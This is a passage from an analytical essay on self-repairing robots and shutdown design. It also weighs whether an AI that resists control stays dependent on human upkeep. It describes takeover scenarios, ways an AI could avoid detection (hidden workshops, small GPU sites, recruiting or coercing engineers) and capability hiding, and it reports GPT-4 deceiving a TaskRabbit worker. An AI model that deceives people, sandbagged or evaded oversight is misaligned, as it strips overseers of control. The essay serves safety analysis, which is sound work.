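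The weakness of this solution is that for a few seconds the stop depends on the robot's own software, which may be what has gone wrong. Designers can limit the risk by using a simple controller, separate from the AI model, to make the robot sit down. They can also add a hardware timer that cuts the power after, say, three seconds, whether or not the robot has reached the floor. The robot could then fall and hurt someone, but letting it postpone its own shutdown indefinitely may be more dangerous.

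Robots that adapt to damage complicate shutdown a little. A robot with a missing leg or a locked knee can't sit down in the usual way, so sitting down needs to be tested with the same faults as walking. The experiments on damaged walking robots measured speed, distance or success at a task, so a robot that had learned to limp could pass all those tests and still have no safe way to stop.

A fall may also damage the robot, and its repair system would then have a real fault to fix, even though people had stopped the robot deliberately.

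### What counts as healthy

Every repair system needs a definition of a healthy machine. If healthy means "moving and answering messages", the system can't tell a robot that someone has switched off from a broken one, and it might send a mechanic to change the robot's battery and restart it. This could happen even if no one had told the system to resist people and it had no wish to survive, because its definition of healthy doesn't allow for robots that were switched off on purpose.

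Software in data centres already makes this kind of decision. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for AI, sells a system called Mission Control that monitors machines for error signals and changes in performance. When a measurement crosses a threshold, the system takes the machine out of use, moves its work elsewhere and starts an automatic recovery so that the job can continue. Customers want this when a GPU fails, but if someone unplugs a server to stop an AI agent, recovery software that detects only that the server has stopped responding might restart the agent on another one.

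A better design has at least three states: working, faulty and held. A robot is held when a person has stopped it, and this counts as healthy and needs no repair. The repair system must find a fault and confirm that there is no hold before it does anything to the robot. It should also classify a robot as faulty if its stop button doesn't work, even if the robot walks perfectly.

The hard case is a stop that nobody has recorded, which may happen when someone in a hurry pulls out a battery. If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 goes silent by accident once every 100 hours, the fleet will have 240 silent robots a day. If one in 1,000 silent robots was stopped on purpose, a system that always revives them would overrule a person about once every four days. The safe rule is to leave a silent robot alone until someone has checked it. At three minutes a check, that would keep one person busy for half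 of every hour, day and night. A fleet of 100,000 would need 50 people at any moment, and its owner would be under strong pressure to automate the checks.

The definition also needs to cover physical locks. Factory technicians put a padlock on a machine's power switch while they work inside, so that nobody can start it by mistake. The Karlsruhe disassembly robot mills past stuck screws, and similar software could misclassify a padlock as a stuck fastener. Designers would have to mark locks, seals and stop buttons as things the robot may never cut, even to save time.

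### Repairs that stay with people

Owners can keep a robot dependent on people by allowing only people to repair or replace certain parts. The obvious ones are the stop circuit, the brakes, the separate safety computer and the switch that disconnects the battery. These could sit in a sealed compartment, and a replacement safety computer could keep the motors off until a person approved it with a code.

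The robot in the earlier cannibalisation example has 20 modules that each last 2,000 hours on average. If only people may replace two of these, the safety modules, and robots have unlimited spares for the other 18, the robot needs a person about once every 1,000 hours instead of once every 100. That saves most of the human labour. If people stop coming, only about 5% of the robots will still be working after 3,000 hours, or roughly four months of non-stop work. That figure would be 22% if the robots could move safety modules from broken machines to working ones. Making each safety module work in only one robot would prevent these swaps.

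But people also want safety parts to be very reliable. If each lasted 20,000 hours, the robot would need a person only about every 14 months, and withholding that visit would be a weak way to stop it. An expiring permit avoids this problem. The safety computer could require a new code every month and shut the robot down safely if none came. That would suit a warehouse better than a hospital, where a lost connection or a bankrupt supplier could stop machines that patients rely on.

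Requiring human approval for repairs has a similar drawback, because someone who has to approve hundreds of battery swaps a day will soon approve everything without looking. It makes more sense to let robots do routine swaps alone, and to require approval for any repair that touches a safety part, changes the robot's design or brings back a robot that people have put on hold. Approval also has to come before the work starts. If a log shows that robots rebuilt a stop circuit overnight, it is useful evidence, but the rebuilt circuit is already in use by the time anyone reads it.

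Some of the control can be built into the spare parts. A small chip in a motor can be used to verify who made it, and the robot's controller can reject parts that fail the check. Operators could also log every part that leaves the store and check whether robots were taking more than their repairs needed. If a fleet had 50 broken wrists and took out 80 new ones, someone should find out where the other 30 went, because they might be going into new robots.

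Checking that a part is genuine doesn't prevent cannibalisation, since a motor taken from a broken robot is genuine. To prevent it, the log has to record which robot each part belongs to, and a person has to release the part before it can work in another robot. Robots could bypass these safeguards if they could replace the controller that runs the check, so the controller should be one of the parts that only people can replace.

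Such controls also affect people who do repairs. Phone makers have paired parts in similar ways that make independent repair harder, and a 2024 Oregon law banned the practice for many consumer devices. A robot maker could use safety as an excuse to monopolise repairs. If only the few parts that stop the robot were restricted, independent mechanics could still replace the rest.

### What the rules require

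The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. A 2006 directive remains in force until then, and dealers may go on selling machines that were already on the market under it. The regulation mentions machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" but doesn't define the phrase, and it doesn't mention self-repair.

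The phrase "self-evolving" matters most where machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping an arm. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must then assess the system. A controller that learns to make a damaged robot limp wouldn't need this assessment unless it also performed a safety function. A robot that replaced its own motor by following a fixed program probably wouldn't count as self-evolving, although its body would have changed more than the limping robot's.

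Some of the general duties do apply to self-repair. Manufacturers must assess hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour, as far as they can foresee them when the machine goes on sale. For a robot designed to work with a damaged leg, that should include hazards from the way it moves when damaged. Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions, so they could test the stop function after every repair. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also be designed to give operators information, where relevant, about what they are going to do and why. For a self-repairing robot, this could be an announcement before each repair.

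Other parts of the law are written for human mechanics. An "operator" is a person who runs, maintains or repairs the machine, so a robot mechanic isn't one. A "substantial modification" is a change that the manufacturer didn't plan and that creates or increases a risk serious enough to need new protective measures. Planned module swaps wouldn't count, but an improvised repair might. The law treats the person who makes such a change as the new manufacturer, but it has no rule for who the manufacturer is when a robot makes the change.

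European Union law is clearer about copies, because under it anyone who makes machinery for their own use counts as its manufacturer. A company whose robots built more robots for its own factory would therefore have to assess every new design, even if it never sold any of the robots.

The rules on restarting carry over from the 2006 directive. Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. After other stops, a machine in automatic mode may restart without a person if this creates no hazard. This exception is reasonable for a packaging line that has paused for more boxes, but it would also let a repaired robot return to work unsupervised. The rules also do not require that a person press the reset button.

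The regulation excludes road vehicles, seagoing ships, military machines and equipment built for temporary use in research laboratories, so it doesn't cover robotaxis, DARPA's crewless ship or most experimental self-repairing robots.

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers both the robots and the work cells around them. It updates the 2011 edition with more detailed requirements for safety functions and new ones for cybersecurity. It is written for robots that people install and maintain, and doesn't cover self-repair. ISO is also preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", such as legged and other balancing robots. That standard should address robots falling when they lose power, but its announced scope doesn't include self-repair either.

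These gaps are understandable, since almost no robot on sale repairs anything beyond its battery supply. The European Commission can add categories to the list of machines that need special assessment, and it must report on the safety requirements by July 2028. It could use that review to require that no machine can release its own emergency stop or another machine's.

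## Does dependence on human upkeep limit an AI that resists control?

Emergency stops, permits and safety standards work only while people can reach the controls. An AI system that bypassed them all would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips, which people supply for now. Writers on AI risk have long disagreed about how much protection this gives. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, quote Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. *Wanted*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists such claims under "They Will Need Us".

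### Killing everyone as a form of suicide

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared losing a conflict with a very capable AI to a scenario where "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died tomorrow, the AI would stop running too, probably when the grid failed.

AI Impacts argues that even a capable AI couldn't be confident of doing all these jobs itself until it had tried, so relying on untested skills would put its future at risk. Robots with hands as good as ours would help, but most people have such hands and still can't do a chip technician's job.

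An AI that resists control could first practise running a chip factory or a power grid. People would be more likely to notice this than the AI's intentions, which are hard to read, because a trial run needs buildings, deliveries and a lot of electricity. This part of the argument is convincing for today's economy, where no AI system could run either one unnoticed.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, summarises a related claim by one speaker that superintelligence will arrive before AI can maintain itself, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would survive. This reassurance would no longer hold if AI could maintain itself before superintelligence arrived.

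AI Impacts accepts that its argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. An AI without them might not care about surviving, but it would also have less reason to seize power. That lowers the danger but doesn't remove it, since people sometimes commit murder-suicide.

The argument also depends on waiting being safe for the AI. As a made-up example, suppose an AI puts its chance of surviving without people at 20%. If it otherwise expects to run for decades, attacking them would be foolish. If it is 90% sure that its developers will delete it next week, attacking would double its chance of survival. Dependence on people would therefore do least to restrain an AI that expected them to shut it down.

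A commenter on the AI Impacts post objected that it overlooks partial solutions, and asked what someone with the influence of a finance chief at a medium-sized technology company could do to help an AI keep running without people. Some of the options would look like ordinary business, such as buying spare servers or adding solar panels and batteries to a data centre. These would keep the AI running for longer, perhaps by years, but they wouldn't replace a chip factory.

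### Would anyone notice the build-up?

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would notice a conventional build-up of robots and factories and attack it before it was complete. It gives this as one reason extinction scenarios so often rely on nanotechnology, which an AI could in theory build quickly and out of sight. The post's own scenario does not involve nanotechnology. In it, an AI first takes over one country by ruling through a human puppet, and robots there then build more robots for about a year. Chip factories are the main difficulty.

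A government can keep inspectors out, but outsiders could still notice a large build-up from the magnets and electricity it needs. A million humanoids with 3.5 kg of rare-earth magnets each would need 3,500 tonnes, about seven times the amount the United States imported from China in August 2026. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs at 700 watts each, plus the same again for cooling and other equipment, would draw 140 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 American homes. A group of 1,000 GPUs would need only 1.4 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory. Outsiders would therefore have a good chance of detecting an attempt to replace the world's industry, but could easily miss an AI that only needed a small site to hide in.

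People who noticed the build-up would also have to object to it. In the industrial boom that Binder describes, investors put large sums into robot factories because the factories are so profitable. In that economy, an AI seeking independence could wait for people to build the robots and then try to take control of them, without needing a secret factory. The visibility of a build-up is a good reason to doubt a sudden attempt in the next year or two, but a much weaker one once companies are making millions of robots for their own reasons.

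### What RAND and the International AI Safety Report say about upkeep

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its researchers tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, but couldn't rule out engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the planet.

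In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the project's leader, Michael Vermeer, lists four things an AI would need:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

The last requirement arises because it is hard to kill everyone at once. Some people would survive the first disaster, and the AI would have to keep acting while society collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's judgement that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" in the disease scenario. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four requirements would fail.

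RAND's standard for surviving without people is easier to meet than Cotra's standard for self-sufficiency. The AI would have to last only until it had finished its task, so it might manage with a few years' worth of stored chips, solar panels and working robots, without making new chips.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, including deception, persuasion, evading oversight and replication, which here means copying software onto existing hardware. None of the seven is operating robots, repairing machines or supplying power, though the report says the list is incomplete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes earning or seizing money and computing power among its loss-of-control capabilities, but also omits physical upkeep.

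The International AI Safety Report does consider physical reach when it discusses where people use AI. It lists how critical the system is, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do as factors that affect the risk. An AI with permission to operate a power grid could do a lot of physical damage without any robots of its own.

The report judged in February 2026 that AI systems were not yet capable of causing a loss of control. Part of its evidence is now out of date. Lo and Zhao describe a later test at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents helped break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September 2026, still lists accessing real-world systems and resisting shutdown among the things AI would have to get much better at.

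RAND and the International AI Safety Report differ about upkeep partly because they cover different outcomes. An AI can't kill everyone if it stops running partway through, but it might take control of a country whose people keep its power on.

### Ruling people instead of replacing them

Cotra accepts that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would be "taking themselves down with us". But she thinks they could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical work. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before adopting safety measures.

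The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, made a similar objection to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of its 9 million people. The group argues that once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else.

The example shows that a conqueror needn't kill many people, but Germany also had an army in the country and factories at home to supply it. An AI would need soldiers, police or robots that obeyed it. One commenter pointed out that RAND had deliberately limited its question to extinction, so the objection doesn't refute its findings, though it does show why they offer limited reassurance.

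Would an AI that needed people at least have to treat them well? Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a simple bargaining model to find out. People and an AI divide a stock of resources. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people, and x the share of resources that would leave people as well off as they were before AI. If the AI cares nothing for people and they can't harm it, a deal that benefits both sides is possible only when

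θ < 1 − x

as long as keeping people at work doesn't take a share larger than x. In the version Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, x is one-fifth. People could then still gain from the relationship only while the AI would lose more than a fifth of its output without them. Every maintenance job that robots learn to do raises θ.

Even below that limit, people might do badly. If the AI has a much stronger bargaining position, people get either just enough to keep them working or what they would have if talks broke down, whichever is more. Both could be less than they had before AI. In this model, dependence gives people some bargaining power but doesn't guarantee them a good life.

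Lo and Zhao ask whether dependence on human upkeep would make AI systems more helpful over time. Systems that share the same model and servers may all fail together, and people then choose which to restore. If people favour the ones that have helped them, being helpful improves a system's chance of surviving such a failure. This advantage shrinks if people choose badly, and vanishes once AI systems can do enough of their own restoration, even if people choose perfectly. A fleet of robots that could repair its own data centre would be a step towards that point.

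Lo and Zhao's model is reassuring in one case. If AI systems can't restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI, and the AI never drives the number of people to zero. This supports the AI Impacts argument, but it depends on Lo and Zhao's assumptions about how the human and AI populations affect each other. Neither their model nor Mohseni's used data on how real AI systems behave.

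Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect any such arrangement to be temporary. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if a superintelligence were building a power plant, people would only slow it down. Mohseni makes a less speculative comparison with horses and mules, most of which the United States lost after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

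### How many people, and which ones

An AI that still needed people could hire them, deceive them or threaten them. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests it might steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and pay people to do whatever it needed. AI Impacts thinks this would be difficult because the people with the relevant skills live all over the world and disagree about a lot. It would be easier to win over a small group in one place.

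As Cotra noted in the Asterisk conversation, a few thousand people would be easier to recruit or coerce than the tens of millions she thinks AI needs today. A group that small would also be more likely to keep a secret.

We can estimate the effect on secrecy by assuming that each person who knows about a plot has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a year, independently of the others.

| People who know | Chance that nobody exposes it in a year |
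|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

The 0.1% is invented, and real plotters influence one another. A secret that tens of millions of people had to keep would get out.

But most of the tens of millions of people whose work an AI depended on wouldn't need to know they were supporting it. A miner in Chile already helps to sustain AI without being told which chips the copper ends up in, and an AI that took power quietly could leave that miner's job and wages unchanged. The need for so many workers would be a strong protection against an AI that killed or openly enslaved them. It would be a weak one if the AI left them at work, because they would have to find out what had happened, believe it and act together to withhold their labour.

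It might take far fewer people to stop the AI than to sustain it. If one company makes an essential machine, a few hundred of its engineers could do more to stop the AI by refusing to work than a million drivers could. The engineers' skills also make them hard to replace, whereas an AI could direct a new driver through an earpiece. But the engineers would be the obvious people to bribe or threaten, and because there are so few of them, their refusal may be fairly easy to overcome.

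There is little direct evidence about how well an AI could recruit such people. In a test that OpenAI described in 2023, its GPT-4 model told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved an online puzzle for it. Researchers had helped set up the exchange. Getting a stranger to do a two-minute task is very different from getting a chip engineer to maintain a machine for years, especially after the engineer learns that the employer is an AI.

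### When people need the machines too

Withholding upkeep from machines that deliver food, treat water or run hospitals could kill people, whereas withholding it from a robot that stacks boxes would only inconvenience its owner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a future AI infrastructure to power grids, which people can't switch off without very serious consequences. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) include people's dependence on AI among the reasons a simple off switch might not be enough.

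The occupied Netherlands also provides a real case of people withdrawing essential labour. In September 1944 about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike at the request of their government in exile, to hinder the German army. The Germans used their own staff to run military trains and blocked food shipments to the west of the country for several weeks. The strike and the blockade contributed to a famine that killed around 20,000 people. Both sides had needed the railway, but the Germans could replace enough of the workers to meet their own needs.

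How long each side can hold out depends on its stocks as well as its skills. If people stopped maintaining a fleet of delivery robots that could run for six months without new parts, and the city it served had food for a week, they would probably resume maintenance long before the robots stopped. Self-repair would widen the gap by making the robots' stock of parts last longer. People could narrow it by keeping food reserves, ordinary lorries and enough drivers who still knew the routes.

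Such reserves cost money every year and seem wasteful until someone needs them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing work over to AI doesn't by itself mean losing control permanently, because people may keep replacement options and the power to change the arrangement. A city that has kept its drivers could stop a dangerous fleet with much less disruption than one that has let them all go.

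*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower way for people to lose control. If AI companies could always outbid others for land, energy and materials, markets might stop maintaining some of the infrastructure that people need to live, even if no AI seized anything. The machines would need less help from people, who would depend more on the machines' owners.

### Machines too small to need a mechanic

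An AI might avoid the problems of wrists, gears and bearings by using microscopic machines. Cotra imagines that AI systems might eventually run on something like bacteria, which could copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. In the Asterisk conversation, she said it was hard to be confident that this route is very unlikely.

Bacteria are the best evidence that such machines are possible. They feed, repair themselves and multiply without factories, and some double in number in under half an hour. But they don't run AI models or make computer chips. Even the frog-cell clusters described earlier needed researchers to supply loose cells. None of these examples comes close to an engineered organism that could maintain a data centre.

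The forum post about robotic infrastructure describes a similar limit. It says an AI might program living things to carry out tasks but couldn't move its own computations into them, so it would still need chips and electricity. An AI that invented true nanotechnology would no longer need them, but the post notes that many people think this is unlikely.

The AI would also have to develop microscopic machines before it could rely on them. If people did some of the laboratory work, as in the route Cotra describes, they would have a chance to notice what the AI was doing, though a biology laboratory is much easier to overlook than a chip factory. Such machines are a reason not to count entirely on an AI's need for human upkeep to limit it, but so far the evidence for them is an analogy with nature.

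### Policies built on dependence

Mohseni recommends monitoring both how capable AI is and how much of its labour, chips and power still requires people. Cotra similarly wants a count of the people behind AI. This monitoring would be relatively cheap and would replace guesses with data.

A single count of workers could be misleading, though. Suppose AI production employs a million people, but 990,000 of them do jobs that could lapse for five years without stopping it, so the other 10,000 matter much more. It would help to know how long each stage of production could continue without its workers and how long it would take to train their replacements.

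The most informative test would be to run a factory without people and see when it stopped. But a successful trial would also show the AI that it could run the factory alone, removing the uncertainty that AI Impacts relies on. AI Impacts similarly calls asking an AI to test whether it could recreate itself "an obviously dangerous request". Researchers could still learn a lot, and more safely, from maintenance records or by testing single stages in factories not connected to one another.

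An AI might also pretend to need help. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, capable systems may have reason to hide their abilities, whatever their goals. A rule to halt AI once it no longer needed people could have the same effect, so a robot that could fix a pump itself might keep calling a technician.

A country could require that humans, not machines, carry out certain steps in making chips, maintaining power stations or building robots. This would give people leverage only if the AI had no other supplier. In Mohseni's model, if several identical groups can provide what the AI needs, they undercut one another until none gains from its position. A joint agreement could prevent this, but the benefits would go to whoever controlled the step, and everyone else would depend on how that group used its power.

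Reserving a job for humans by law would not make an AI dependent on them if robots could also do the job, because an AI that resists control could break the law. The law might still help inspectors notice such an AI, since robots doing the reserved work would be a warning sign. To make an AI dependent, people would have to keep it from getting the tools or know-how for the job. That would mean not training AI systems on the work of the technicians who do it, even though companies would have a strong reason to do so.

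**Unexplained robots and chips could be a warning sign.** Cotra suggests that an AI attempting a takeover would try to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this. Inspectors could compare sales of chips, motors and magnets with the number of machines that owners report, and compare each site's electricity use with its reported activity.

Self-repair could add robots that would not appear in sales figures. If owners scrap 10,000 robots a year and a hidden workshop restores half of them, the workshop gains 5,000 robots without buying any. Inspectors would therefore have to track each robot until someone destroyed it or removed the parts that are hard to replace. In a fast-growing industry with millions of new robots a year, record-keeping errors could easily hide 5,000.

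### Would competition wear these limits away?

Binder expects competition between countries to defeat attempts to stop automation. Even if the United States and China agreed to give up the robots, they would have to stop every other country from acquiring the technology, and he writes that "someone would say yes."

Companies face the same pressure on a smaller scale. The International AI Safety Report warns that businesses may cut back on safeguards, such as limits on an AI's access and permissions, when these are expensive or slow to develop. A chip maker that kept 500 technicians for safety's sake would have higher costs than a rival that replaced them.

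Competition could also make governments less dependent on their citizens. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A government with automated factories and weapons would need them much less, and might then have little interest in keeping people in jobs, except for jobs that protected its own control over the machines.

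That exception is one reply to Binder. A government that wants to defeat its rivals still has good reason to want an off switch for its own AI. Without waiting for a treaty, it could keep people in charge of maintaining its chip plants or operating its grid's main switches, just as nuclear powers guard their weapons without their enemies' agreement. It might still use the machines against its own people, but it would have a motive to stop an AI from taking them over.

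Binder's reasoning suggests that a modest limit on automation might also slow growth only slightly at first. By the calculation described earlier, until its production had grown 20-fold, a country that reserved one task in 20 for people could grow almost as fast as one that reserved none. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four years. In practice the limit would slow growth more, partly because factories would have to wait for people at night, but it could still slow growth much less than refusing automation altogether.

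After those four years the limit would start to have an effect, and a rival without one would pull ahead. Mohseni recommends securing commitments while people still have leverage, so that they bind AI systems later. But a future AI might be able to find a way around whatever enforces them. Waiting would make the commitments harder to secure, because people would be negotiating with a stronger AI that needed less from them.
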